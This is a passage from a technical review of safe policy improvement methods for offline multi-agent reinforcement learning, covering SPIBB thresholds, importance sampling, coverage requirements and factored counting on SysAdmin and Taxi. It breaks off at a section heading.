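The new formula is smaller than the old one whenever 2^|S| is at least 4|S||A|. The exceptions are problems with very few states and very many actions, such as one where a large team repeatedly faces the same few situations.

Wienhöft and colleagues also derive a slightly tighter version. They treat each two-way choice as a coin with an unknown bias, start from a uniform prior, and compute the width of the interval that holds the bias with the required probability. The posterior is a beta distribution, and the slack becomes

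$$\zeta^\beta = \frac{4V_{max}}{1-\gamma}\Big(1 - 2I^{-1}_{\delta_T/2}\big(\tfrac{N_\wedge}{2}+1,\ \tfrac{N_\wedge}{2}+1\big)\Big) - \big(\rho(\pi_I,\hat M)-\rho(\pi_0,\hat M)\big), \qquad \delta_T = \frac{\delta}{|S|^2|A|^2}$$

Here I⁻¹ is the inverse of the incomplete beta function. The threshold has no closed form, so one finds it by binary search. For 8 machines it is about 15 million, compared with 16 million in the table.

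The savings were measured on much smaller problems, two with 25 states and one with 376. Wienhöft and colleagues ran SPIBB with a threshold set by hand, computed the corresponding slack, and then ran SPIBB again with the lower thresholds that their formulas give for the same slack. In the gridworld, the beta version started to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. At such thresholds the matched slack is vacuous, so the experiment shows that a lower threshold lets the policy depart from the baseline with less data, but it does not test an informative guarantee. They also report that the threshold falls by a factor of 10 at around 100 states, but their formulas give a factor of about 5 at 100 states and 10 at around 250.

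The effect of chain length is worth checking before applying the construction to a large team, because the formula accounts for the number of auxiliary states but has no term for the length of a chain. Later auxiliary states receive fewer observations, since each receives only those that every earlier choice passed on. Errors along the chain also add up without discounting. In the gridworld, a move has four outcomes, so the chain is short. But if each of 8 machines has three possible next conditions, one joint action has 6,561 outcomes.

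Even taken at face value, the two-successor threshold for 8 machines is 16 times the length of the whole log. The second column of the table does not change.

### Which joint actions the baseline shows

Transitions are spread unevenly over the state-action pairs. Every SysAdmin run starts with all machines good and idle, so 50,000 trajectories visit that joint state at least 50,000 times, which is probably the best coverage any joint state gets. Suppose the baseline policy has each agent choose between its two actions with equal probability. With 8 machines there are 256 joint actions, and each occurs about 195 times in the starting state. With 16 machines, each occurs 0.8 times on average. With 32 machines, the expected number of pairs of trajectories that start with the same joint action is 0.3, so probably no two trajectories do.

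This may explain a small discrepancy in Bianchi and colleagues' paper. In the main text, they report that very few state-action pairs are above the threshold when whole joint states and joint actions are counted, but in the appendix they report that none are. Either can be true, depending on team size and the threshold.

In a typical real baseline, each agent has a usual local action and occasionally departs from it, rather than choosing uniformly at random. If the agents depart independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of the local probabilities, which shrinks quickly as more agents depart at once. The table below shows the average number of visits to one joint state needed to collect 20 observations of a particular joint action, assuming each agent takes its usual action with probability 0.9 and its other action with probability 0.1.

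| Agents that depart from their usual action | Visits needed, 8 machines | Visits needed, 32 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 5,200 |
| 2 | 3,800 | 47,000 |
| 4 | 300,000 | 3.8 million |

The log therefore contains mostly the usual joint action and small variations on it. If an improvement requires four particular agents to switch actions at the same time, the baseline will hardly ever produce it, even though each of the four takes its other action in a tenth of visits. Such improvements are a major reason for having a central controller.

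A baseline can randomise over plans for the whole team instead of randomising each agent's action separately. If a controller chooses between two such plans with a fair coin, 40 visits to a joint state give about 20 observations of each plan there, whether the team has 3 agents or 300. SPIBB can then shift probability to the better plan, but it can never combine some agents' actions from one plan with other agents' actions from the other. For methods that count joint actions, a baseline with a few coordinated alternatives is far more useful than one with a lot of independent noise.

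A deterministic baseline is the other extreme, and SPIBB returns it unchanged however long the log is. A team's baseline can also fall between the two extremes. If 3 of 8 agents randomise between their two actions and the other 5 follow fixed rules, the log contains at most 8 of the 256 joint actions in any joint state, regardless of its length.

As agents are added, the share of bootstrapped state-action pairs approaches one. When it reaches one, the constrained policy set Π0 contains only the baseline, so SPIBB returns the baseline. A safety test would not reveal that the policy has not changed. It is more informative to count the joint states in which at least two joint actions reach the threshold.

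### Reweighting trajectories instead of counting pairs

An older approach avoids counting pairs altogether. High-confidence policy improvement, a family of methods that Laroche and colleagues compare with SPIBB, estimates the new policy's return by importance sampling. It gives each recorded trajectory a weight, which is larger if the new policy would have been more likely than the baseline to take the recorded actions. When the agents choose independently given the joint state, the weight of a trajectory with H steps is

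$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid \bar s_t)}{\pi_{0,i}(a_{i,t}\mid \bar s_t)}$$

where a_{i,t} is agent i's local action at step t. The average of weight times return is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return, provided the baseline gives some probability to everything the new policy does. The method computes a lower confidence bound on this estimate and accepts the new policy only if the bound is high enough.

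The formula contains no transition model, so it doesn't depend directly on |S| or |A|. Laroche and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and note that the guarantees extend to infinite state spaces. But they also note that the estimates have high variance, and they cite a 2017 result by Guo and colleagues that the amount of data required grows exponentially with the horizon. For a fixed V_max, SPIBB's error term grows only linearly with 1/(1 − γ), its closest equivalent to a horizon. When Laroche and colleagues searched over settings for the importance-sampling method in their single-agent benchmark, the best value of its confidence parameter δ was 0.9, which under the usual interpretation allows a 90% chance of failure.

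With a team, the importance weight is a product over agents as well as steps. Suppose each agent's baseline policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy makes a modest change, choosing one of them with probability 0.658. The average squared ratio for one agent at one step is then 2(0.658² + 0.342²) ≈ 1.1. If the choices are independent, the average squared weight of a whole trajectory with n agents and T steps is about 1.1^(nT).

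For one agent and 20 steps, this is 6.7, which is manageable. It grows to about 4 million for 8 agents and about 3 × 10²⁶ for 32 agents, where the exponent is 640. The variance of the average weight is this value minus one, divided by the number of trajectories, so reducing the standard error to 0.1 with 32 agents would take about 3 × 10²⁸ trajectories.

The average weight is 1 by construction, but half of all trajectories in the 32-agent case have a weight below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The average depends on very rare trajectories with enormous weights, which a log of 50,000 trajectories will not contain. Without them, the estimated return will almost always be close to zero, however good the new policy is, so the method will reject the new policy and keep the baseline, as SPIBB does.

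The weights stay manageable if the new policy changes little, because every agent that follows the baseline contributes a ratio of exactly 1. To keep the average squared weight below 100 in this example, the new policy may alter at most 48 of the 640 individual choices, which is enough to change two agents for the whole run. Importance sampling could therefore certify a small local change in a big team, but not a modest change to every agent at once.

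### Value estimates for actions nobody took

Most offline learning methods offer no SPI guarantee. They learn a value function, which estimates the return from each state and action, and then choose the action with the highest estimate. When joint actions are missing from the dataset, these methods suffer from extrapolation error because they evaluate the function at inputs the dataset doesn't contain. Each estimate depends partly on estimates at the next state, so an error at an unseen action spreads to states that the data cover well. The learner can't correct these errors without access to the real system.

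*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a 2021 result by Yang and colleagues that, in cooperative teams, the speed of this spread depends on the number of possible actions relative to the amount of data. Each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions.

A well-known remedy is to subtract a penalty from the value of actions outside the dataset. *B3C* (2025), a paper on a simple offline multi-agent method, notes that a naive penalty on the joint policy can become far too large, and that performance then falls significantly as the number of agents increases. The 32-machine example shows why. In any joint state, almost every joint action is outside the dataset, so the penalty applies to nearly all of them.

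As the team grows, the main problem is that most joint actions have no data, so no standard deviation describes the errors in their estimates. Choosing the maximum over more actions is only a minor part of the problem. If all estimates had independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, the largest of 256 errors would average about 2.8 standard deviations, and the largest of 4.3 billion about 6.3.

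### How much coverage is necessary

Perhaps these failures only reflect poor algorithms, and a cleverer one could manage with the same log. The theory of coverage addresses this. Its central quantity compares how often a target policy visits each pair with how often the dataset contains it:

$$C^\star = \max_{s,a}\ \frac{d^{\pi^\star}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here d is how often the target policy π*, usually an optimal one, visits each pair, and μ is how often that pair appears in the dataset. If a pair makes up 20% of the target policy's visits but 1% of the data, its ratio is 20. If the data doesn't contain the pair at all, C* is infinite.

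For a single decision-maker, the data only need to cover the target policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises a 2021 theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues that on the order of |S|H²C*/ε² samples suffice to come within ε of the optimum, where C* measures how poorly the data cover the target policy. If C* is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes offline coverage as "inherited, not constructed". An online learner could visit the missing state-action pairs, but an offline learner cannot.

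A cooperative team under one controller is a single decision-maker with a large action set, so the theorem should apply to it, although it was not written for teams. The log needs to cover only one good joint policy, not all of them, but C* still grows with the team. If the baseline flips a fair coin for each agent and the target policy is deterministic, the ratio in the starting state is already 2ⁿ, which is 256 for 8 machines and 4.3 billion for 32. Multiplying by the 9ⁿ joint states gives 18ⁿ, the number of joint state-action pairs.

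That product comes from a sufficient condition, so less data may be enough. A simple argument gives a lower limit for problems with no structure. Only one of the 2ⁿ joint actions may earn any reward, and a log that omits it doesn't reveal which one it is. Structure weakens this argument, because data on other joint actions may reveal something about the missing one. How much structure can reduce the data a cooperative team needs, and what lower bound remains, seems to be open. The sharp lower bounds below are for games.

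Positive results exist for cooperative teams, but they rely on strong coverage assumptions. *Scalable Multi-Agent Offline Reinforcement Learning and the Role of Information* (Zamboni, Brunetti and Restelli, 2025) studies a team whose reward is the sum of individual rewards. Each agent learns from its own records and those of the agents that share information with it. The gap from the optimal return includes a term that grows linearly with the number of agents and two bias terms, which arise because an agent's local view does not fully determine its rewards and transitions.

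The theorem also assumes that one constant C works for every policy: the policy may visit any pair of state and joint action at most C times as often as the pair appears in the data. No dataset can make C small. In a fixed starting state with 2ⁿ joint actions, at least one joint action gets at most 1/2ⁿ of the data. A policy that always opens with that action spends at least 1 − γ of its discounted time on that pair, so C is at least (1 − γ)2ⁿ. For 32 machines and γ = 0.9, this is about 430 million. The theorem's guarantee multiplies its error terms by the square root of C, which is at least about 21,000 in this example.

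Zamboni and colleagues nevertheless obtained useful policies for a simulated factory with 20 agents from 1,000 episodes of uniformly random behaviour. The policies improved when agents shared information with nearby agents, but got worse when they shared it too widely. Learning from sparse joint data can evidently work, but their theorem does not explain why because its constant is so large here.

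### Games need more than teams do

When agents have their own interests, the usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Data that covers only the equilibrium strategies is not enough to find the equilibrium. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) proves this for two players with opposite interests, using a game in which each player moves once.

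In a two-player game, the first player chooses a₁ or a₂ to maximize the payoff, and the second chooses b₁ or b₂ to minimize it. The log contains three of the four combinations in equal shares, with payoffs of 0.25 for (a₁, b₁), 0.5 for (a₁, b₂) and 0.75 for (a₂, b₂). The payoff for (a₂, b₁) is missing. If it is 0, the equilibrium is (a₁, b₁). If it is 1, the equilibrium is (a₂, b₂). Both candidate equilibria appear in the log, but no algorithm can determine from it which one is correct, even with more data on the same three combinations. Whatever strategies an algorithm outputs, in at least one of the two games the players' separate gains from deviating add up to 0.25 or more.

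Now suppose the log is the same, but the two agents are a team and both want a high payoff. The baseline policy that produced the log earns 0.5 on average. Switching to (a₂, b₂) earns 0.75, which we can read directly from the log. The team might miss a payoff of 1 at the unseen combination, but SPI does not require the best policy, so the log is sufficient for the team even though the earlier game cannot be solved from it.

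Cui and Du show that learning an equilibrium from logged data requires unilateral coverage, which means the log must cover the equilibrium and every combination in which exactly one player deviates from it. They prove that no weaker assumption suffices in general. The next table compares the coverage requirements in one joint state, for agents with two local actions and a deterministic target.

| Goal | Joint actions to cover | 8 agents | 32 agents |
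|---|---|---|---|
| A better policy for a team | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An equilibrium of a game | n + 1 | 9 | 33 |
| Every policy | 2ⁿ | 256 | 4.3 billion |

Later work mostly confirms this. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) describes full coverage as rarely possible in practice and treats unilateral coverage as necessary and sufficient for games with any number of players. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) notes that unilateral coverage is necessary only in the worst case. In some games, covering the one deviation that looks most profitable given the data is enough, and this substantially reduces the number of samples required.

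*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) raises a more practical objection, that the condition is circular because checking it requires knowing the equilibrium. The single-agent coefficient C* has the same defect, since it depends on an unknown optimal policy. SPIBB's threshold is cruder, but an operator can check it by counting samples.

*Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (Cui and Du, 2022) gives an algorithm for games with any number of players. The number of samples it needs grows with the sum of the players' action counts instead of their product, which seems at first to remove the exponential growth in the number of players. For 32 players with two actions each, the sum is 64 and the product is about 4.3 billion.

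An error bound for a whole strategy can be tighter than the average of separate bounds for its joint actions. Suppose a strategy plays 256 joint actions equally often and the log has 4 observations of each. Bounding the error in each action's average separately gives a bound proportional to 1/√4 = 0.5, and averaging the 256 bounds still gives 0.5. Bounding the error in the overall average directly uses all 1,024 observations, so the bound is proportional to 1/√1024, or about 0.03.

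This helps in games because an equilibrium may require players to randomise over many combinations. A team gains little, because a single controller always has an optimal policy that picks one joint action in each state. The requirement also still grows with the square of the number of joint states and in proportion to the coverage coefficient, which is at least 4.3 billion if the data come from 32 players each choosing an action by a fair coin flip.

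Cui and Du state the result in two versions, one based on the coverage of the log itself and one based on the distribution that generated it. The second version holds only once the dataset is large compared with 1/p_min, where p_min is the smallest positive probability of any pair. For the coin-flipping players with SysAdmin's state space, 20 steps and δ = 0.05, it requires more than 3 × 10¹² samples.

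*Exploiting Structure in Offline Multi-Agent RL* (Zhan, Fujimoto et al., 2024) restricts the value functions instead of the data. It assumes a low interaction rank, which roughly means that the value is a sum of terms that each combine the actions of only a few agents. It proves that such functions are significantly more robust when the new policy's joint actions differ from those in the log. Its theorems concern approximate equilibria, not improvement over a baseline, but the reasoning behind them also applies to teams. If a term involves only two agents, the log has to contain their four combinations of local actions, regardless of what the other thirty agents were doing.

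## Counting by factor instead of by joint state and action

In one step of SysAdmin, a machine's next condition depends only on its own condition, its neighbours' conditions and its agent's action. A log in which no joint state repeats may therefore still contain thousands of examples of the same local situation. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) uses these examples by counting local situations instead of joint states. Its algorithm, Factored SPIBB, can need far less data than SPIBB if it is given the correct dependency structure.

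### How the counts work

Factored SPIBB takes one input that SPIBB does not, the dependency function D_k, which assigns each state-action pair to a component of factor k. For each transition in the log and each factor, the algorithm adds one to the count of the matching component. With 8 factors, a single transition therefore adds eight observations, one for each factor. The estimated distribution of a component j is again a set of observed frequencies, and the estimated transition function is the product over the factors:

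$$\hat P_k(x \mid j) = \frac{n(x, j)}{n(j)}, \qquad \hat T(\bar s' \mid \bar s, \bar a) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \hat P_k\big(\bar s'[S_k] \mid D_k(\bar s, \bar a)\big)$$

Simão and Spaan give the example of a controller for the temperatures T₁, T₂ and T₃ of three rooms. The first room shares a wall only with the second, so its next temperature depends on T₁ and T₂ but not on T₃. To predict that temperature when the rooms are at 18, 20 and 15 degrees, the algorithm can use every record with the first two rooms at 18 and 20, whatever the temperature of the third. If each thermometer has ten possible readings, there are 1,000 joint states but only 100 combinations of T₁ and T₂.

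The algorithm bootstraps a state-action pair if any one of its components has too few observations:

$$(\bar s, \bar a) \text{ is bootstrapped} \iff n\big(D_k(\bar s, \bar a)\big) < m_k \ \text{ for at least one } k$$

The rule has to be this strict because the return depends on the whole next state, and one badly estimated factor is enough to spoil the prediction. In the three-room example, however, this strictness removes most of the benefit. If the rooms are in a row, the middle one borders both of the others, so its component contains all three temperatures. For a given action, its count is therefore the count of the joint state. No pair reaches a given threshold sooner than it would under plain counting, although the estimates for the outer rooms do improve. The savings appear in longer rows, such as a row of ten rooms, which has ten billion joint states but at most 1,000 local situations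 per room.

Even then, the rule becomes harder to satisfy as the team grows. Suppose the log covers 90% of the situations that each machine encounters, and coverage is roughly independent across machines. In a team of 8, all the machines are in covered situations 43% of the time. In a team of 32, this falls to 3%. If machine 1 is in a situation where the log has too few examples of either of its actions, every joint action is bootstrapped, so the policy can't change what machine 17 does either.

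### Deriving the threshold

As in SPIBB, the estimated distribution over next states must be within ε of the true one, in total absolute difference, for every state-action pair that is not bootstrapped. Simão and Spaan begin by dividing ε equally among the K factors. Replacing the true distributions with the estimated ones, one factor at a time, changes the joint distribution at each step by exactly that factor's error, because the other factors' probabilities still sum to 1. If each factor's error is at most ε/K, the total change after K replacements is at most ε.

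Next, they apply Weissman's inequality to a single component with n observations:

$$\Pr\Big(\big\|P_k(\cdot \mid j) - \hat P_k(\cdot \mid j)\big\|_1 \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\Big) \le 2^{|Dom(S_k)|}\, e^{-n\varepsilon^2/(2K^2)}$$

Here |Dom(S_k)| is the number of values that factor k can take. It replaces the number of joint states in the exponent of 2.

All components have to be accurate at the same time. If there are |Q| of them, the union bound lets each one fail with probability at most δ/|Q|. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ/|Q| and solving for n gives the threshold:

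$$m_k = \frac{2K^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{|Q|\,2^{|Dom(S_k)|}}{\delta}$$

The slack ζ has the same form as in the SPIBB theorem. Simão and Spaan assume that the rewards are known, but note that the method could also estimate a reward that is a sum of local terms.

The factor K² comes from dividing the allowed error among the factors. It is probably larger than necessary, because the proof covers the worst case, in which the errors of all the factors add up in full. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, adds exactly across independent factors, and the total absolute difference is at most the square root of twice the divergence. A proof using the divergence should therefore give a threshold that grows in proportion to K, up to logarithmic terms.

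### Experiments on Taxi and a small SysAdmin

Simão and Spaan ran three experiments. The first used Taxi, a standard problem with 500 states and 6 actions, and a baseline policy that chose better actions more often but still randomised. They repeated each run 1,000 times and recorded the mean return and the 1% quantile, the return that only the worst 1% of runs fell below. The table shows the results with 50 trajectories.

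| Algorithm | Mean return | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −25.91 | −27.09 |
| Unconstrained, flat model | −16.43 | −27.24 |
| Unconstrained, factored model | 5.56 | −4.71 |
| SPIBB | −24.36 | −26.54 |
| Factored SPIBB | −5.94 | −9.72 |
| Relaxed SPIBB | −16.60 | −19.70 |
| Relaxed Factored SPIBB | −1.08 | −4.32 |

Factored SPIBB began to improve on the baseline at 20 trajectories, and SPIBB at 50. But at 50 trajectories, the factored model without the safety constraint did better than Factored SPIBB, even in its worst runs. The constraint helped on smaller datasets, where both unconstrained methods sometimes returned policies worse than the baseline.

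The second experiment used a version of SysAdmin with 8 machines in a ring, each either working or not. It has 256 states and 9 actions, presumably one to restart each machine and one to do nothing, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of machines but the number of actions does not. The number of pairs that Factored SPIBB bootstrapped fell quickly as the dataset grew from 20 to 200 trajectories. After that, the algorithm bootstrapped nothing and performed as well as the unconstrained factored method.

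The third experiment used the same network with a deterministic baseline that always took the action with the second-highest value, so every state had room for improvement. Only the factored algorithms improved on the baseline. An action that the baseline never takes in one state may still occur in other states that are locally the same for each machine. The average error of the factored transition estimates fell to about 0.5, while that of the flat estimates barely changed.

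This result depends on how the deterministic baseline chooses its actions. In the experiment, the choice depended on the whole network, so the log contained different actions in the same local situation. If each agent instead followed a fixed local rule, such as restarting its machine whenever it is faulty, each local situation would always occur with the same action. The log would then contain no examples of the other action, even when counted by factor. Many hand-written rules for teams are probably of this kind.

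Simão and Spaan set the thresholds in these experiments by searching for the smallest values that kept each algorithm safe, not by using the theorem. They chose 20 for the components in Taxi and 10 in SysAdmin. For a slack of a tenth of the maximum return, with δ = 0.05 and their discount factor of 0.99, the theorem's formula gives about 19 billion observations per component in this SysAdmin. This assumes that a machine depends on itself, its two neighbours and whether the controller restarts it. Because they chose the thresholds to keep the algorithms safe, the safe results are not an independent test of safety.

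### Local actions

In a team, counting by factor helps little if each joint action still needs separate counts. Suppose a machine's next condition depends on its own and its neighbours' current conditions, which have 81 possible combinations. With 8 machines there are 256 joint actions, so that machine would have 81 × 256 = 20,736 components. With 32 machines it would have about 350 billion.

Bianchi and colleagues therefore include in each factor's label only the local actions that affect that factor. In SysAdmin, these are one agent's two possible actions, so each machine has 81 × 2 = 162 components regardless of the size of the ring. A joint action can now pass the threshold without appearing in the log, as long as each agent's part of it has appeared often enough in the same local situation.

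If each of 8 agents departs from its usual action a tenth of the time, it takes about 300,000 visits to one joint state to see four particular agents depart together 20 times while the others act as usual. With counting by factor, 20 examples of one agent's unusual action take about 200 visits to its local situation, and those visits can be in different joint states.

With 8 machines in a ring, Bianchi and colleagues' algorithm had a mean return of 22.3. On the same data, a version of SPIBB with tree search that counts whole states and joint actions had 13.4, and the baseline had about 12. Bianchi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to better use of the data. But the two algorithms also search for joint actions in different ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counting by factor.

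### The threshold for eight machines in a ring

The count of 162 components is consistent with the dynamics of the JuliaPOMDP version of SysAdmin. Each machine has nine possible conditions. Its two neighbours affect it only through their statuses, which have three possible values each and so nine combinations. Its agent has two actions, which gives 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 components. Adding the neighbours' loads, which have no effect, to the labels would raise the count to 1,458. Replacing the neighbours' individual statuses with the number that are faulty and the number that are dead would lower it to 108.

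Treat each machine as one factor with nine values, so that K = 8 and |Q| = 8 × 162 = 1,296. With γ = 0.9 and a slack of a tenth of the maximum return, ε is 0.0025. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is

$$m_k = \frac{2 \cdot 8^2}{0.0025^2}\,\log\frac{1296 \cdot 2^9}{0.05} \approx 20{,}480{,}000 \times 16.4 \approx 3.4 \times 10^8$$

This is far below the 9.5 × 10¹² observations per pair that the original SPIBB formula requires, but the K² multiplier makes it about 20 times higher than the two-successor threshold of Wienhöft and colleagues. The advantage of counting by factor is that there are far fewer components than pairs to count. The next table compares how long a log each method needs if the log covers all components, or all pairs, equally.

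| Machines in the ring | Factored threshold | Transitions needed, factored | Transitions needed, two-successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44 million | 7.2 × 10⁹ | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 8 | 340 million | 5.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| 32 | 5.8 billion | 9.4 × 10¹¹ | 9 × 10⁴⁷ |

The requirement no longer grows exponentially with the size of the ring, but it is still far beyond the available data. The largest log for this problem has about a million transitions, or about 6,200 observations per component on average. At that count, the error term in ζ is 23 times the maximum return. Reducing it to the maximum return would take 3.4 million observations per component, more than three times the length of the whole log, and the guarantee would still rule out nothing if rewards are never negative.

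A finer division into factors doesn't necessarily help. Suppose we treat a machine's status and load as separate factors, and the load depends only on the machine's own condition and action. Then there are fewer components and each gets more data, but K doubles to 16, which raises the threshold to about 940 million.

### A step the proof does not cover

Simão and Spaan prove that the transition estimates are accurate for every pair that isn't bootstrapped, then say that the rest of the proof is similar to Laroche and colleagues'. One part of that proof does not carry over directly, because it relies on each well-observed pair having occurred at least N∧ times, so that the log also records what happened afterwards under the baseline. In the factored version, a pair can count as well observed even if it never occurred.

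For example, a system might have two switches and a fuse. The baseline always turns on exactly one switch, chosen at random, so the log has many examples of each switch being turned on. The joint action of turning on both therefore passes the threshold, but it leads to a state with both switches on, which isn't in the log. The fuse's component has no observations in that state, so every action there is bootstrapped and the new policy copies the baseline. If the fuse blows whenever both switches are on, copying the baseline at that point can't prevent it.

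In the estimated model, the value of that state depends on the default the programmer chose for a component with no data. With a favourable default, the planner turns on both switches, and the formula for ζ may even indicate an improvement. More data from the same baseline never corrects this. If the baseline very occasionally turns on both switches, a few lucky observations can have the same effect as a favourable default.

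A pessimistic default for poorly observed components would remove the problem in this example, but it would also make the model undervalue states where the baseline performs well and there is little data.

### Failures with a common cause

A shared power supply breaks the independence that the product form assumes. Suppose two machines fail only when their shared supply fails, which happens in 10% of steps. With enough data, the algorithm correctly estimates that each machine fails 10% of the time. But the product predicts that both fail together in only 1% of steps and that exactly one fails in 18%, although neither ever fails alone. The absolute errors in the joint distribution sum to 0.36, however long the log is.

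The bound for 8 machines requires a total error of at most 0.0025. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.36 gives a slack of 14.4 times the maximum return under the theorem's formula, and the reported ζ does not include this slack.

The actual loss may be much smaller, depending on the reward. SysAdmin's reward is a sum over machines, so its expected value in the next step depends only on each machine's own probabilities, which the model gets right. Correlation affects the expected reward only in later steps, because failed machines affect their neighbours. If the reward instead requires at least one machine to stay up, the model underestimates the risk of losing that reward in the next step by a factor of ten.

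An operator can check this assumption in the log by comparing how often factors change at the same time with the product of their separate probabilities. If the factors share a cause, adding that cause to the state solves the problem only if its value is known before the step. An unpredictable power cut, for example, would still hit both machines at once. Treating the two machines as one factor works, but that factor has 81 values, so the threshold has to account for 2⁸¹ subsets of values instead of 2⁹.

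### The hub of a star network

A star needs far more components than a ring, because the central machine depends on all the others. The central machine has nine conditions and two actions, and each of its n − 1 neighbours has three possible statuses, which gives 18 × 3ⁿ⁻¹ components. Each outer machine has only 54.

| Machines in the star | Hub components, neighbours listed separately | Hub components, faulty and dead neighbours only counted |
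|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39,366 | 648 |
| 16 | 258 million | 2,448 |
| 32 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 9,504 |

The hub raises the threshold only slightly because |Q| is inside the logarithm. For 8 machines, it rises from 340 million to about 410 million. But the hub's data are now divided among exponentially many components, and the bootstrapping rule requires the hub's component to reach the threshold before the policy can change any action, including those of the outer machines.

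The last column avoids this by using the additional knowledge that only the fractions of faulty and dead neighbours matter in the JuliaPOMDP dynamics. The label can therefore record two numbers instead of a list of statuses. If some neighbours affect the hub more than others, this label groups together situations that behave differently.

In a star network of 16 machines, Bianchi and colleagues' algorithm reached a mean return of 37.1 with 10,000 trajectories, compared with 21.2 for the baseline. At 20 steps per trajectory, the dataset had 200,000 transitions, while the hub had 258 million possible components. Probably either their labels grouped many of these components together, or the runs kept revisiting a small number of them.

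### What a missing dependency does

The theorem holds only if the dependency function is correct. Simão's later statement of it includes this condition as "given the dependency function" of the underlying system. An unnecessary dependency only increases the amount of data needed. For example, adding an irrelevant neighbour with three statuses triples the number of components.

A missing dependency is more dangerous because it makes the data look better than they are. Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.05 if its neighbour works and 0.45 if its neighbour has failed, and the neighbour works in 90% of the logged observations. If the dependency function omits the neighbour, the algorithm pools the two cases and estimates a failure probability of 0.09. The pooled component has more observations than either case alone, so it passes the threshold sooner.

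When the neighbour is dead, the total error is 2 × (0.45 − 0.09) = 0.72, and more data does not reduce it. The estimate is about right on average as long as the neighbour works 90% of the time, as it did under the baseline. The prediction gets worse under a new policy that lets neighbours die more often. Because the model leaves out the harm of letting them die, planning with it may well produce such a policy.

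### Learning the structure from the log

*Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* (Simão and Spaan, also 2019) estimates the dependencies from the data. The operator supplies only d, the maximum number of variables, called parents, that any factor depends on. Every set of d variables is a candidate for containing a factor's parents. For each factor and action, a separate learner returns either a distribution or a signal that the evidence is insufficient. If any learner returns this signal for a state-action pair, the algorithm bootstraps the pair.

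They tried two kinds of learner. The first, SL, relies on the fact that once the true parents are known, no other variable improves the prediction. It combines each candidate parent set with every other candidate in turn, and accepts the set if the resulting predictions all agree and are based on enough data. The second, k-meteorologists, compares candidates in pairs. It adds up each one's squared prediction errors in the cases where the two disagree, and after enough disagreements it discards the one with the larger total.

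Comparing candidate sets takes more data than using a known structure. In a ring of 8 nine-condition machines, d is 3 and there are 56 candidate sets. SL needs data on pairs of these sets, and a pair can involve six machines, which have 9⁶ = 531,441 combinations of conditions. SL also uses a separate learner for each action, so in a team it would split the log among all the joint actions. To be useful for large teams, it would need to include local actions as additional variables.

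In a stock-trading problem with six stocks, Factored SPIBB with the correct structure needed about 50 trajectories to find the optimal policy, the k-meteorologists version needed 200, and SPIBB needed 10,000. The ranking was similar in a SysAdmin network of 9 machines. In Taxi, which has only four variables, the structure learners were slightly more conservative than SPIBB. So learning the structure can take much less data than ignoring it, at least when each factor depends on only a small part of the state.

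The guarantee requires learners that, with high probability, return only accurate distributions, and the experiments did not enforce this. On small datasets in SysAdmin and stock trading, both learners chose parent sets that left out many parents. SL compared only combinations that appeared in the log, because otherwise it couldn't learn the structure of Taxi, where some combinations never occur. As a result, its structure estimates sometimes got worse with more data. Simão and Spaan also tuned the learners' thresholds to use little data while staying safe. They ran 50 repetitions per setting, so the reported 1% quantile is close to the worst run and gives little information about rarer failures.

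If d is too small, no candidate contains all the true parents, and the proof no longer applies. In a star, the correct d is the number of machines, so the only candidate is the full state.

This algorithm also always treats bootstrapped pairs as the end of the run, with no further reward. That is pessimistic if rewards are never negative. In a problem like Taxi, where the baseline's return was about −26, ending the run can look better than continuing.

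### Sharing counts between identical parts

Another kind of prior knowledge is that several transitions have the same probability. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* describes each transition with a formula in unknown parameters and pools the counts of state-action pairs that have the same formulas. The operator has to know which pairs share formulas, but not the parameter values.

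In SysAdmin with a ring of 8 machines, pooling joint state-action pairs would mostly combine rotations and mirror images of the same situation, typically 16 of the 11 billion pairs at a time. Pooling components across machines would help more. If all the machines follow the same rules, it reduces the number of components to estimate from 1,296 to 162 and gives each one eight times as much data.

The paper also removes some actions without using any data. For each state, it computes the best policy's return if chance always went against it. An action can't be optimal if its return would be lower than this even with chance always in its favour. Removing these actions reduced the data needed in Taxi and Pac-Man by up to a factor of 100. The test probably removes few actions in SysAdmin, where any machine may fail or survive, so an action's best-case return is above the best policy's worst-case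 return. A more exact test uses the formulas themselves, but in a gridworld one solver took six hours to decide about a single state-action pair, and the other reached its 12-hour limit.

Pooling reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100 in the gridworld and in a rock-paper-scissors game. But in Taxi, rock-paper-scissors and a resource-gathering problem, some of the 1,024 runs returned policies worse than the baseline, and the losses were larger with pooling than with SPIBB. With pooling, a wrong estimate affects every state-action pair that shares it, so errors no longer average out across the state space. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors suppressed the losses and kept the gain in data efficiency.

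According to the paper, all of these losses are within the slack ζ that the theorem allows. In rock-paper-scissors with a threshold of 200, ζ is 41.36. The game has 20 rounds, each worth between −1 and 1, so the returns of any two policies differ by at most 40.

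## Why computing the improved policy is intractable even with enough data

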